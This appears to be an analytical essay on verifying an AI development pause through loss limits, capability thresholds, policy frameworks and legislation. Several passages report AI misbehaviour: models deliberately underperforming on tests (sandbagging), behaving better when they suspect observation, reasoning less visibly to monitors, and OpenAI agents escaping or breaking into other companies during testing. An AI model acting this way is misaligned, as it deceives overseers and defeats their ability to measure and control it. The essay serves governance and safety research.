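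Average losses per token can't be compared directly between developers, because each developer has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one model's tokeniser cuts a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, and the model's average loss per token is 1.0. A second model's tokeniser cuts the same text into 200 longer tokens, and that model's average loss is 1.2. The second model predicts the text slightly better despite its higher average, because its total loss is 240 and the first model's is 250. Dividing each total by the number of bytes gives figures that can be compared, 0.25 for the first model and 0.24 for the second.

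Loss per byte is comparable between models only if it is measured on the same text, since some texts are much easier to predict than others. GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out in March 2023, and their developers have published losses of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.313 for Claude 1. These figures don't show which model was better because each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

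### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published losses for 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The table combines some of these figures, reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of finished models:

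| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In a post, Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and predicts further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, reaching those levels would take 17 and 28 months.

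The recent rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the sudden drop came from two years of delayed research arriving at once. Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact. One possible cause is a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would distort the comparison if OpenAI did not correct for it.

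### Why a loss limit catches better algorithms

If algorithmic efficiency triples, a developer can reach a given loss with a third of the compute. A FLOP limit would let that developer train a better model, whereas a loss limit would stop it at the same loss as before. With a loss limit, nobody has to predict the rate of algorithmic progress or lower the limit on a schedule.

In December, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. They therefore fell below the compute threshold in California's and New York's laws. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心. Anthropic's loss curve, by contrast, shows clear progress over the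 year, with loss falling from 0.250 in April to 0.237 for its best released model and 0.225 for an unreleased one in November.

Loss also has advantages over ordinary tests. Models don't quickly reach a perfect score on it, and it may fall before anyone has designed a test for the new abilities that come with a lower loss. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

### Improvements after pretraining

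Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties, which the AI Futures Project lists in its reply: loss figures from different labs are hard to compare, loss is far removed from tests that someone could act on, it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

The most serious of these for a pause is that loss does not reflect later training. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, although o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index. A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not lower its loss either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He considers loss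 a good candidate for one of the measures to track, but thinks it misses "at least half the picture".

An independent estimate comes close to that half. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 openly released reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. If the result applied to the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The 95 per cent interval for the share of progress that would continue is wide, from 35 to 75 per cent. These models were also developed without a loss limit, and companies forbidden to improve pretraining would have more reason to improve everything else.

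In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the AI Futures Project's reply, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit. To prevent this, a pause would need a separate rule for post-training.

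*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, argues that a loss limit could make AI development more dangerous. Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, but objects that it misses gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can easily distort it, and that limiting it would push them towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models. Mistakes in how reinforcement learning rewards a model can teach it to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Among four models that went through post-training together, those with stronger base models behaved better in Anthropic's automated audits. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest.

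Kaplan admits that this evidence is preliminary. The largest model was also the most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better only because it suspected it was being watched. OpenAI has contrary evidence that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. This finding is a reason to tie the limit to progress in monitoring, as Pachocki proposes. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will get stronger too. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

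### Choosing a level

No theory connects a particular loss with a particular danger. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Pachocki could connect a loss of 0.76 with mathematical discoveries only after models had made them. Developers would therefore have to choose a limit without knowing which abilities models would gain just past it, and use tests of dangerous abilities to decide whether they had chosen well.

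The relation between loss and ability can also change. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but capability scores did not speed up as much. METR has since suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), this is only a hypothesis, in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

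The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. In the scaling formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, it makes up 1.8172 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.9739. Only the remaining 0.157 can shrink, so small differences in loss represent large differences in training. Lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1 per cent would take a model 46 per cent larger and 46 per cent more data, or about 2.1 times the compute. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, or therefore how much further the loss could fall below a limit of 0.70.

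The distance between loss and practical tests, and the unknown floor on loss, make it hard to decide when to apply a limit. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about either problem, because they think alignment, security and society's preparations are already inadequate and developers should slow down now. They analyse a simple rule under which, for at least the next few months, no developer trains a model with a lower loss than its best existing one. This rule needs no theory of which losses are dangerous, but it would let the leading developer keep its advantage unless all developers shared one limit.

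A loss limit would also add to the overhang, because developers could keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that others might steal these methods, and would prefer a rule that also restricts research into them. They still favour the proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki does not name one in his post. They consider the proposal incomplete rather than harmful, and think companies could add further limits once the standard exists.

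### Making a model look worse than it is

A loss limit gives companies an unusual reason to want bad test results. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text. An auditor would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

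A company can distort a model's measured loss with little harm to its business, because customers don't buy a model for how well it predicts raw text. A company that made a finished model score badly on practical tests would usually have to sell a worse product or lie. Kaplan adds that a developer can raise the measured loss without intending to cheat, for example by changing the training objective or the way the learning rate falls at the end of a run. If the company has a good technical reason for such a change, it may be unclear to an auditor whether the change breaks the rule.

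A developer could also stop a run just above the limit and put more text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. The rule would therefore have to cover every process that improves text prediction, whatever the developer calls it.

### Testing the models

The verifier needs a test text that no developer has seen, so that a company can't train its model to predict that particular text badly. Tests are usually kept secret for the opposite reason, to stop companies from training on the answers to get a better score. The text should be newer than the models' training data and cover many subjects, because a single average can hide large differences between kinds of writing. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) uses a test built from 546 separate domains for this reason.

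Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together a shared dataset fairly easily, and Ivanov's study suggests they are right. He used nine datasets of recent text, grouped into web pages, code and miscellaneous material, and corrected for differences between tokenisers. Models' losses on the three groups correlated strongly, and his main result barely depended on which group he used. This weakens Ord's objection that OpenAI's test favours recent models because they trained on more code.

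Running the test takes little compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to read 10 million tokens, which takes one H100 less than an hour and a half at 40 per cent utilisation. Arranging access is harder, because either the weights have to leave the company or the secret text has to enter it. An embedded evaluator could run the test on a locked machine inside the company, then delete the text and use a new text next time.

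The verifier must test the base model, since post-training changes how a model predicts ordinary text. It must also test every base model the company has, including those the company never plans to sell. In November both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models with lower losses than any of their products, so tests of public models would have missed them. The test can't reveal a hidden model, so the verifier still needs the chip logs and checkpoint records that a compute limit requires.

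Auditors would then have to check the training code, objectives and datasets for anything that artificially worsens the model's predictions. Larsen and colleagues also suggest elicitation, a short extra round of training to bring out abilities a developer has hidden. If a small amount of ordinary pretraining sharply lowered a model's loss, the auditors would have good reason to investigate.

### Knowing the result before training ends

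A developer can calculate a run's FLOP before it starts, but it can only measure the loss during the run or afterwards, so a test can't show that a model has crossed the limit until the forbidden model exists. Developers can reduce this problem by using scaling laws, formulas like the one fitted to DeepMind's models, to predict the loss beforehand. They train a series of small models with the planned method, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to the full-sized run.

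A pause could require such a forecast before a run is approved, then a test at regular checkpoints. The forecast would have to be very accurate, because by the Chinchilla calculation, a 1 per cent error in the predicted loss could mean the run reaches the limit with half the planned compute, or needs twice as much. The curve from earlier models could also be misleading if the run uses a new training method.

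Loss often drops quickly near the end of a training run, when the developer lowers the learning rate, so a run could stay above the limit for months and cross it in the last few days. To allow for this in tests during the run, the verifier could have the developer continue training a copy of each checkpoint while lowering the learning rate, then test the copy. If the copy came close to the limit, the main run would have to stop.

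## Forbidding a level of dangerous capability

Compute, size and text prediction matter to a pause only because they tend to indicate what a model can do. A pause can instead set a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model becomes forbidden or subject to conditions. The threshold applies however the developer produced the ability, so better algorithms, reinforcement learning and distillation need no separate rules. But checking it requires measuring the ability itself, which is much harder than counting chips.

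Suppose a pause forbids models that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Security experts would build simulated networks for the model to attack, and the drafters might set the threshold at 8 successes in 20 attempts. The developer would run the test at agreed points during training. It would stop training if the model reached the threshold, or if the results so far suggested that the model would reach it before the next test.

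A model that breaches this rule can escape detection by chance. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run has a 13 per cent chance of succeeding fewer than 8 times in 20 attempts. With 200 attempts and a threshold of 80, that chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. Extra attempts don't help if the simulated networks are a poor guide to real ones, which only expert judgement can settle.

### Thresholds in company policies

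The leading developers' safety policies already set capability thresholds, mainly for help with weapons, for hacking and for automating AI research. These policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose newest edition took effect in July 2026. The table compares their thresholds for AI research, using a 2025 version of each policy and Anthropic's later wording.

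| Policy | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | the model can fully automate entry-level AI research | the model can dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | the model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer | the model is a superhuman research agent, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
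| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | the company has used the model to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve | none |

Almost none of these thresholds can be checked with a test score alone. The company can decide what counts as "dramatically" or "substantially", and "entry-level research" could mean fixing code or designing experiments. OpenAI's threshold, progress in a fifth of the time, is the most precise, but the faster pace has to last for several months before it counts. By then the company would have gained several generations of models, which a pause is meant to prevent.

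The policies also attach different consequences to a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 version requires safeguards before release at the first threshold. At the second, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. An older edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company proceed if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or had passed one but had the required safeguards. These rules are weaker than a ban on a capability, because they allow the capability with adequate safeguards.

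In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a substantially different version that drops the unconditional promise to pause and presents many of the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework and says the changes reflect lessons from more than two years of use. Anthropic had already revised individual thresholds. In March 2025, according to its change log, it split its threshold for AI research in two and added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. A company may have good reasons for such revisions, but a pause that depended on its policy would change whenever the company edited the document.

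### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would put capability thresholds into federal criminal law. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain warning signs, and temporarily pause advanced AI.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their planned bill, defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The bill they introduced within weeks instead defines it as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover a system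 that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Suppose a model equals people at 60 per cent of tasks, beats them at 30 per cent and does worse at the rest. The summary's definition would cover it because it matches or exceeds human performance at 90 per cent of tasks, but the bill's comparative test would not, because 30 per cent is not most tasks. The change mattered on the day Sanders announced the bill, when OpenAI released its model Astra and its president, Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. People usually use that term for AI that equals human reasoning, so under the "match" test his statement would have given prosecutors an argument that the product was illegal. Either test also depends on which people the model is compared with, since a model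 can beat most adults at chemistry and lose to a professional chemist.

The ban on warning signs is much broader. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting round restrictions and hacking into computers. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, inside or outside a company.

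In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that this would cover existing systems. Schlangen cites a press release in which the sponsors stated that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. A company could dispute whether its model "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, with sentences of up to 20 years in some cases.

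The objection to the wording is persuasive. The traits Schlangen and Roll Call describe are kinds of ability, and most have no stated level. A chatbot that can write a convincing lie can, in some sense, deceive humans. Anyone who had downloaded an open model with one of these traits would possess a forbidden system. The ban on possession also conflicts with the idea of a pause, which would stop new development but let companies keep serving their existing models. Adding a level to each trait would fix much of this, for example by forbidding only models that can hack into a specified class of defended network with a success rate above an agreed threshold.

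Sanders and Casar argue that voluntary restraint has failed. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the senator's staff quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if it outran their safeguards, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to honour them. They also cited the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. Casar told reporters that relying on commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", and that the bill would not pause all AI. Some AI company employees support the bill. In a statement quoted by Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely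 wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games".

Some critics of the bill accept part of that argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long called for a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban by the United States alone. He objects to the ban's length and reach, so a better definition of the traits would not resolve his objection.

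The temporary pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. An inspector could apply the compute limit as soon as the law took effect, but the capability bans would need tests that the department has yet to choose.

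In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract Republican votes. Reason reports that the original bill uses the term once without defining it. The narrower bill would therefore need a definition that distinguishes a model that designs its successor from the models nearly every developer now uses to help engineers write code.

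### A threshold crossed by forecast

Anthropic declared one capability threshold met before observing the ability in a current model. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI improvement. In an October prospectus for investors, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

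A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card, or safety report, for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assesses a single model, while the other statement is about where the company expects its research to go.

The difference would determine what a pause stops. A ban on models that meet the threshold would leave Mythos 5.2 legal but prevent Anthropic from training the successor it expects to meet the threshold. A ban that applied only to observed abilities would not yet affect Anthropic. A ban triggered by the company's rate of progress might stop all its research, because no single model causes that rate.

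Whether progress has "doubled" also depends on the period it is compared with. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and got a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a regulator using that range could not tell whether the company had crossed a threshold of two. A different baseline would give a different answer, because METR's includes most of 2025, when AI tools already helped researchers somewhat.

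A rule based on a forecast can stop a dangerous model before it exists, but that forecast depends heavily on who makes it. Anthropic made its declaration under a policy that no longer promises an automatic halt, whereas a company that knew its forecast would end its training runs would have a strong reason to predict slower progress.

### The timing problem

As with a loss limit, a test can confirm a breach only once the forbidden model exists. By then someone can steal it, staff can use it for research, and the developer has learned how to make another. Testing can also cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a cybersecurity test.

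Testing during training reduces the delay, and more frequent tests reduce it further. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of further post-training, and Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for one after a sixfold increase. These intervals make sense between generations of models but are too long within one run. If a developer tests a model at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fourfold interval puts the next test at 10²⁶ FLOP, so three quarters of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take place between the two tests.

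A half-trained model is also hard to test because it has learned to continue text but can't reliably follow instructions or use tools until post-training. Testers would have to give a copy of each checkpoint a short round of post-training, much as they would lower the learning rate on a copy to test its loss. The full post-training might still add abilities that the short round didn't, so a pause would need further tests during reinforcement learning.

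Forecasts from smaller models could give an earlier warning, but the evidence for them is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published results and found that, as models grew, performance on practical tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on a different dataset, could alter the trend completely. A dangerous skill may therefore not improve smoothly even when text prediction does.

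Forecasts based on earlier generations of models can be somewhat better. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six methods by checking how well each would have predicted the later results of 38 models. It then predicted that the best agents would solve 87 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by the start of 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported about 81 per cent for its leading model. The forecast, made nine months earlier, was off by about six points, which is a modest error. But it could draw on many past results from a popular public test, and a new test of weapons skills would have far fewer.

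A regulator can allow for these errors by setting a lower warning level. If the ban applies at 40 per cent success and past forecasts have missed by up to 10 points, the regulator would refuse any run with a forecast above 30 per cent. This would also forbid some models that would have scored below 40 per cent.

### Tools, effort and deliberate failure

A capability test measures a model together with its tools, its instructions and the time it gets. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that simple agents, with little effort made to bring out their best performance, would solve 54 per cent of the same programming problems, 33 points below their forecast for the best agents. A threshold between the two figures would permit or forbid a model depending on the software that the testers put around it.

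In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated networks. One scenario required 32 steps to take over a corporate network. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and the gains had not levelled off. An attacker could get this improvement by paying for more computing, without special skill.

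The rules of a pause therefore need to specify the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts used to test for each threshold. Testing with a low budget costs less but underestimates what a rich attacker could do, and a fixed budget goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. Engineers may also build better tools for a model a year after it is approved, so the verifier would have to retest old models. The rules would also have to specify what happens if an old model crosses the threshold without new training.

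Models can also fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models documents stating that a score above 50 per cent in arithmetic would lead developers to remove the skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 to 34 per cent. The researchers set up this incentive, and the model was much weaker than today's, but a pause would create a similar real incentive because a high score would stop a model's development.

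Further training is the most promising way to check whether a model is hiding a capability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, training some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Reading the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored full performance. The same training sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

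That last result is less of a problem for a capability ban, because the verifier mainly needs to know what a model can do after reasonable effort, whether or not it concealed the ability. A rule could therefore use the score after fine-tuning as the official result. Choosing how much fine-tuning is reasonable would still be difficult, because enough training would teach a model a dangerous skill that it did not have before.

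Companies may have the same incentive to underperform. The AI Futures Project expects that some might train models to do badly on tests of AI research. Besides fine-tuning, it suggests having automated auditors search the company's work for signs of such training, which could provide evidence of intent that test scores cannot.

### A limit on one overall score

A pause could combine many tests into a single score and cap that. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each test, so that they fit the published results as closely as possible:

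expected test score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent, and one with a capability of 160 should score 73 per cent. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Models don't all have to take the same tests, and researchers can add harder tests when the old ones become too easy.

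On Anthropic's version of the index, a cap of 160 would have allowed o3, which scored 149, and forbidden GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4. Unlike a limit on perplexity, such a cap counts gains from post-training. It also covers broad progress that a list of separate dangers might miss.

But an overall score can hide the ability that matters. Two models can both score 155 even though one is much better at biology and the other at law. A developer could make a model better at hacking or AI research and stay under the cap by neglecting other subjects. The AI Futures Project would therefore focus the index on risky abilities, especially automating AI research, and include private tests that companies can't prepare for. But a narrower index has fewer tests, so each error or flawed test affects the result more.

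The law would also have to specify which version of the index it uses. When Epoch AI adds results and refits the formula, the scores of existing models can change. A legal model could then cross the cap without any change to its weights. Rules for updates would have to keep old and new scores comparable, perhaps by retesting a few reference models each time.

The AI Futures Project mainly proposes using such measurements to adjust other limits, such as how much computing power companies may use for research. This needs less precision than a ban, because an error of a few points would change an allowance rather than make a model illegal. The project also considers letting companies use only models below a certain ECI score to automate AI research. A simpler version would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor could check a model's age from registered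 checkpoints, without testing its capabilities.

### What a verifier needs, and what METR's access settled

Checking a capability threshold requires the same access to unreleased models, checkpoints and chip logs as checking a loss limit. The verifier also needs permission to fine-tune copies of the models, connect them to tools and spend as much on each attempt as the rule specifies.

At least some tests should again stay secret. The company and the verifier also have to agree on margins before testing starts, or they would argue over the uncertainty when a long and expensive run depended on the answer. In the network example, the rule might require a stop if the statistical range around the score includes 40 per cent, even if the score itself is 35.

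METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show what reviewers can learn with inside access. METR estimated the speed-up in Anthropic's research and concluded in November that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. No outsider could have corrected that report from public tests. But other experts still can't check METR's reasoning because of redactions. Anthropic justified these by saying the redacted material could help other developers move faster.

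In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than published evidence suggested.

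Inside access therefore let METR challenge two of Anthropic's descriptions of itself, but it could not make up for the lack of a reliable test. Anthropic's policy covers how reviewers are chosen, when they work and what access they get, and the company can revise those terms. The October finding will also soon be out of date. If limited ability is the main reason for thinking a model safe, METR or another reviewer has to repeat the assessment for each stronger model before the company relies on it.

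## Whether smaller experiments may continue

Almost every limit described so far leaves some training legal. A sub-threshold experiment is a training run or test that falls below a pause's limit. Academics use such experiments to study how models learn, companies use them to adapt models for narrow products, and safety researchers use them to find out whether a model is hiding an ability. Developers also use them to find algorithms that will make their next large model more capable. The same experiment can advance both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful.

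Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research when it delayed pretraining. Lifland would pause AI research and development too, as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, he would have companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Allowing small experiments weakens a pause more if researchers can discover something useful with little compute.

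### How much compute past discoveries needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations that developers had used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the three earlier models behind them. For each one he went back to the original paper, added up the compute of every model trained for it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. Half of the 36 would have been possible with about 10²¹ FLOP in total, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A limit of 8 H100s would also have allowed about half. The table gives five of his examples, with chip speeds converted to H100s:

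| Innovation | What it does | Total compute (FLOP) | Chips, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | basic design of nearly all current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| ZeRO (2019) | spreads a model's training memory over many chips | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | compares tokens with fewer trips to memory | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | not reported |
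| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | reduces the memory needed for earlier text | 1.6 × 10²³ | not reported |

Nine of the innovations took almost no compute. Most of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so a short test can show that they work, although it may need many chips at once.

MIRI's draft agreement would have stopped very little of this work. Of the 36 innovations, 24 used less than 10²² FLOP, MIRI's threshold for monitoring, and all 36 used less than 10²⁴, its threshold for a ban. Barnett's figures are totals for whole papers, so individual runs used even less. DeepMind's experiments on balancing model size and data used about 10²³ FLOP across more than 400 models, an average of at most 2.6 × 10²⁰ per model. The hardware limit would have been a slightly bigger obstacle. Barnett could identify the chips used for 23 innovations, and 16 of these would have fitted within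 MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters, about 16 H100s. The other seven are all ways of dividing training among many chips.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests of whether an idea works at scale, post-training methods, and whatever companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret, so the real amounts of compute were higher. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economise, and might have made the same discoveries with less.

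Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used per innovation also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median innovation would use 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A fixed limit would then hinder discovery more each year, even as better algorithms let developers train stronger models within it. But the growth may only mean that researchers used the chips they had.

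Counting innovations also gives minor and major improvements equal weight. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91 per cent of the efficiency gains at 2 × 10²³ FLOP to the two scale-dependent changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified, the Transformer and a better balance of model size and data. Yet one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could repeat the Transformer experiments in 28 hours. A limit on large runs would not have prevented this discovery, but it would have delayed the larger runs that showed how valuable it was.

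Small experiments can also produce improvements that work at any size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several on small language models and found a combined gain equivalent to up to 3.5 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* applies the same distinction to DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's most useful methods, including multi-head latent attention and a mixture-of-experts design, worked best at scale. Barnett's compute totals for the papers behind these two methods exceed 10²³ FLOP. Under MIRI's rules, inspectors would probably have seen some of those runs, but none of the Transformer runs.

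### How much of a developer's compute goes to research

Experiments take a large share of a frontier developer's computing power, though nobody outside the company can say exactly how large. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. It relied on figures that OpenAI showed investors that September, which included a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI did not know how OpenAI separated "training" from "research", so it combined $3 billion for the first with an assumed $2 billion for the second. It also estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 by assuming that a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip, the run could have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

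Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so final runs almost certainly made up less than half of the spending. The estimate does not separate experiments from the other work in the remainder. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works, but the evidence is mixed because MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not.

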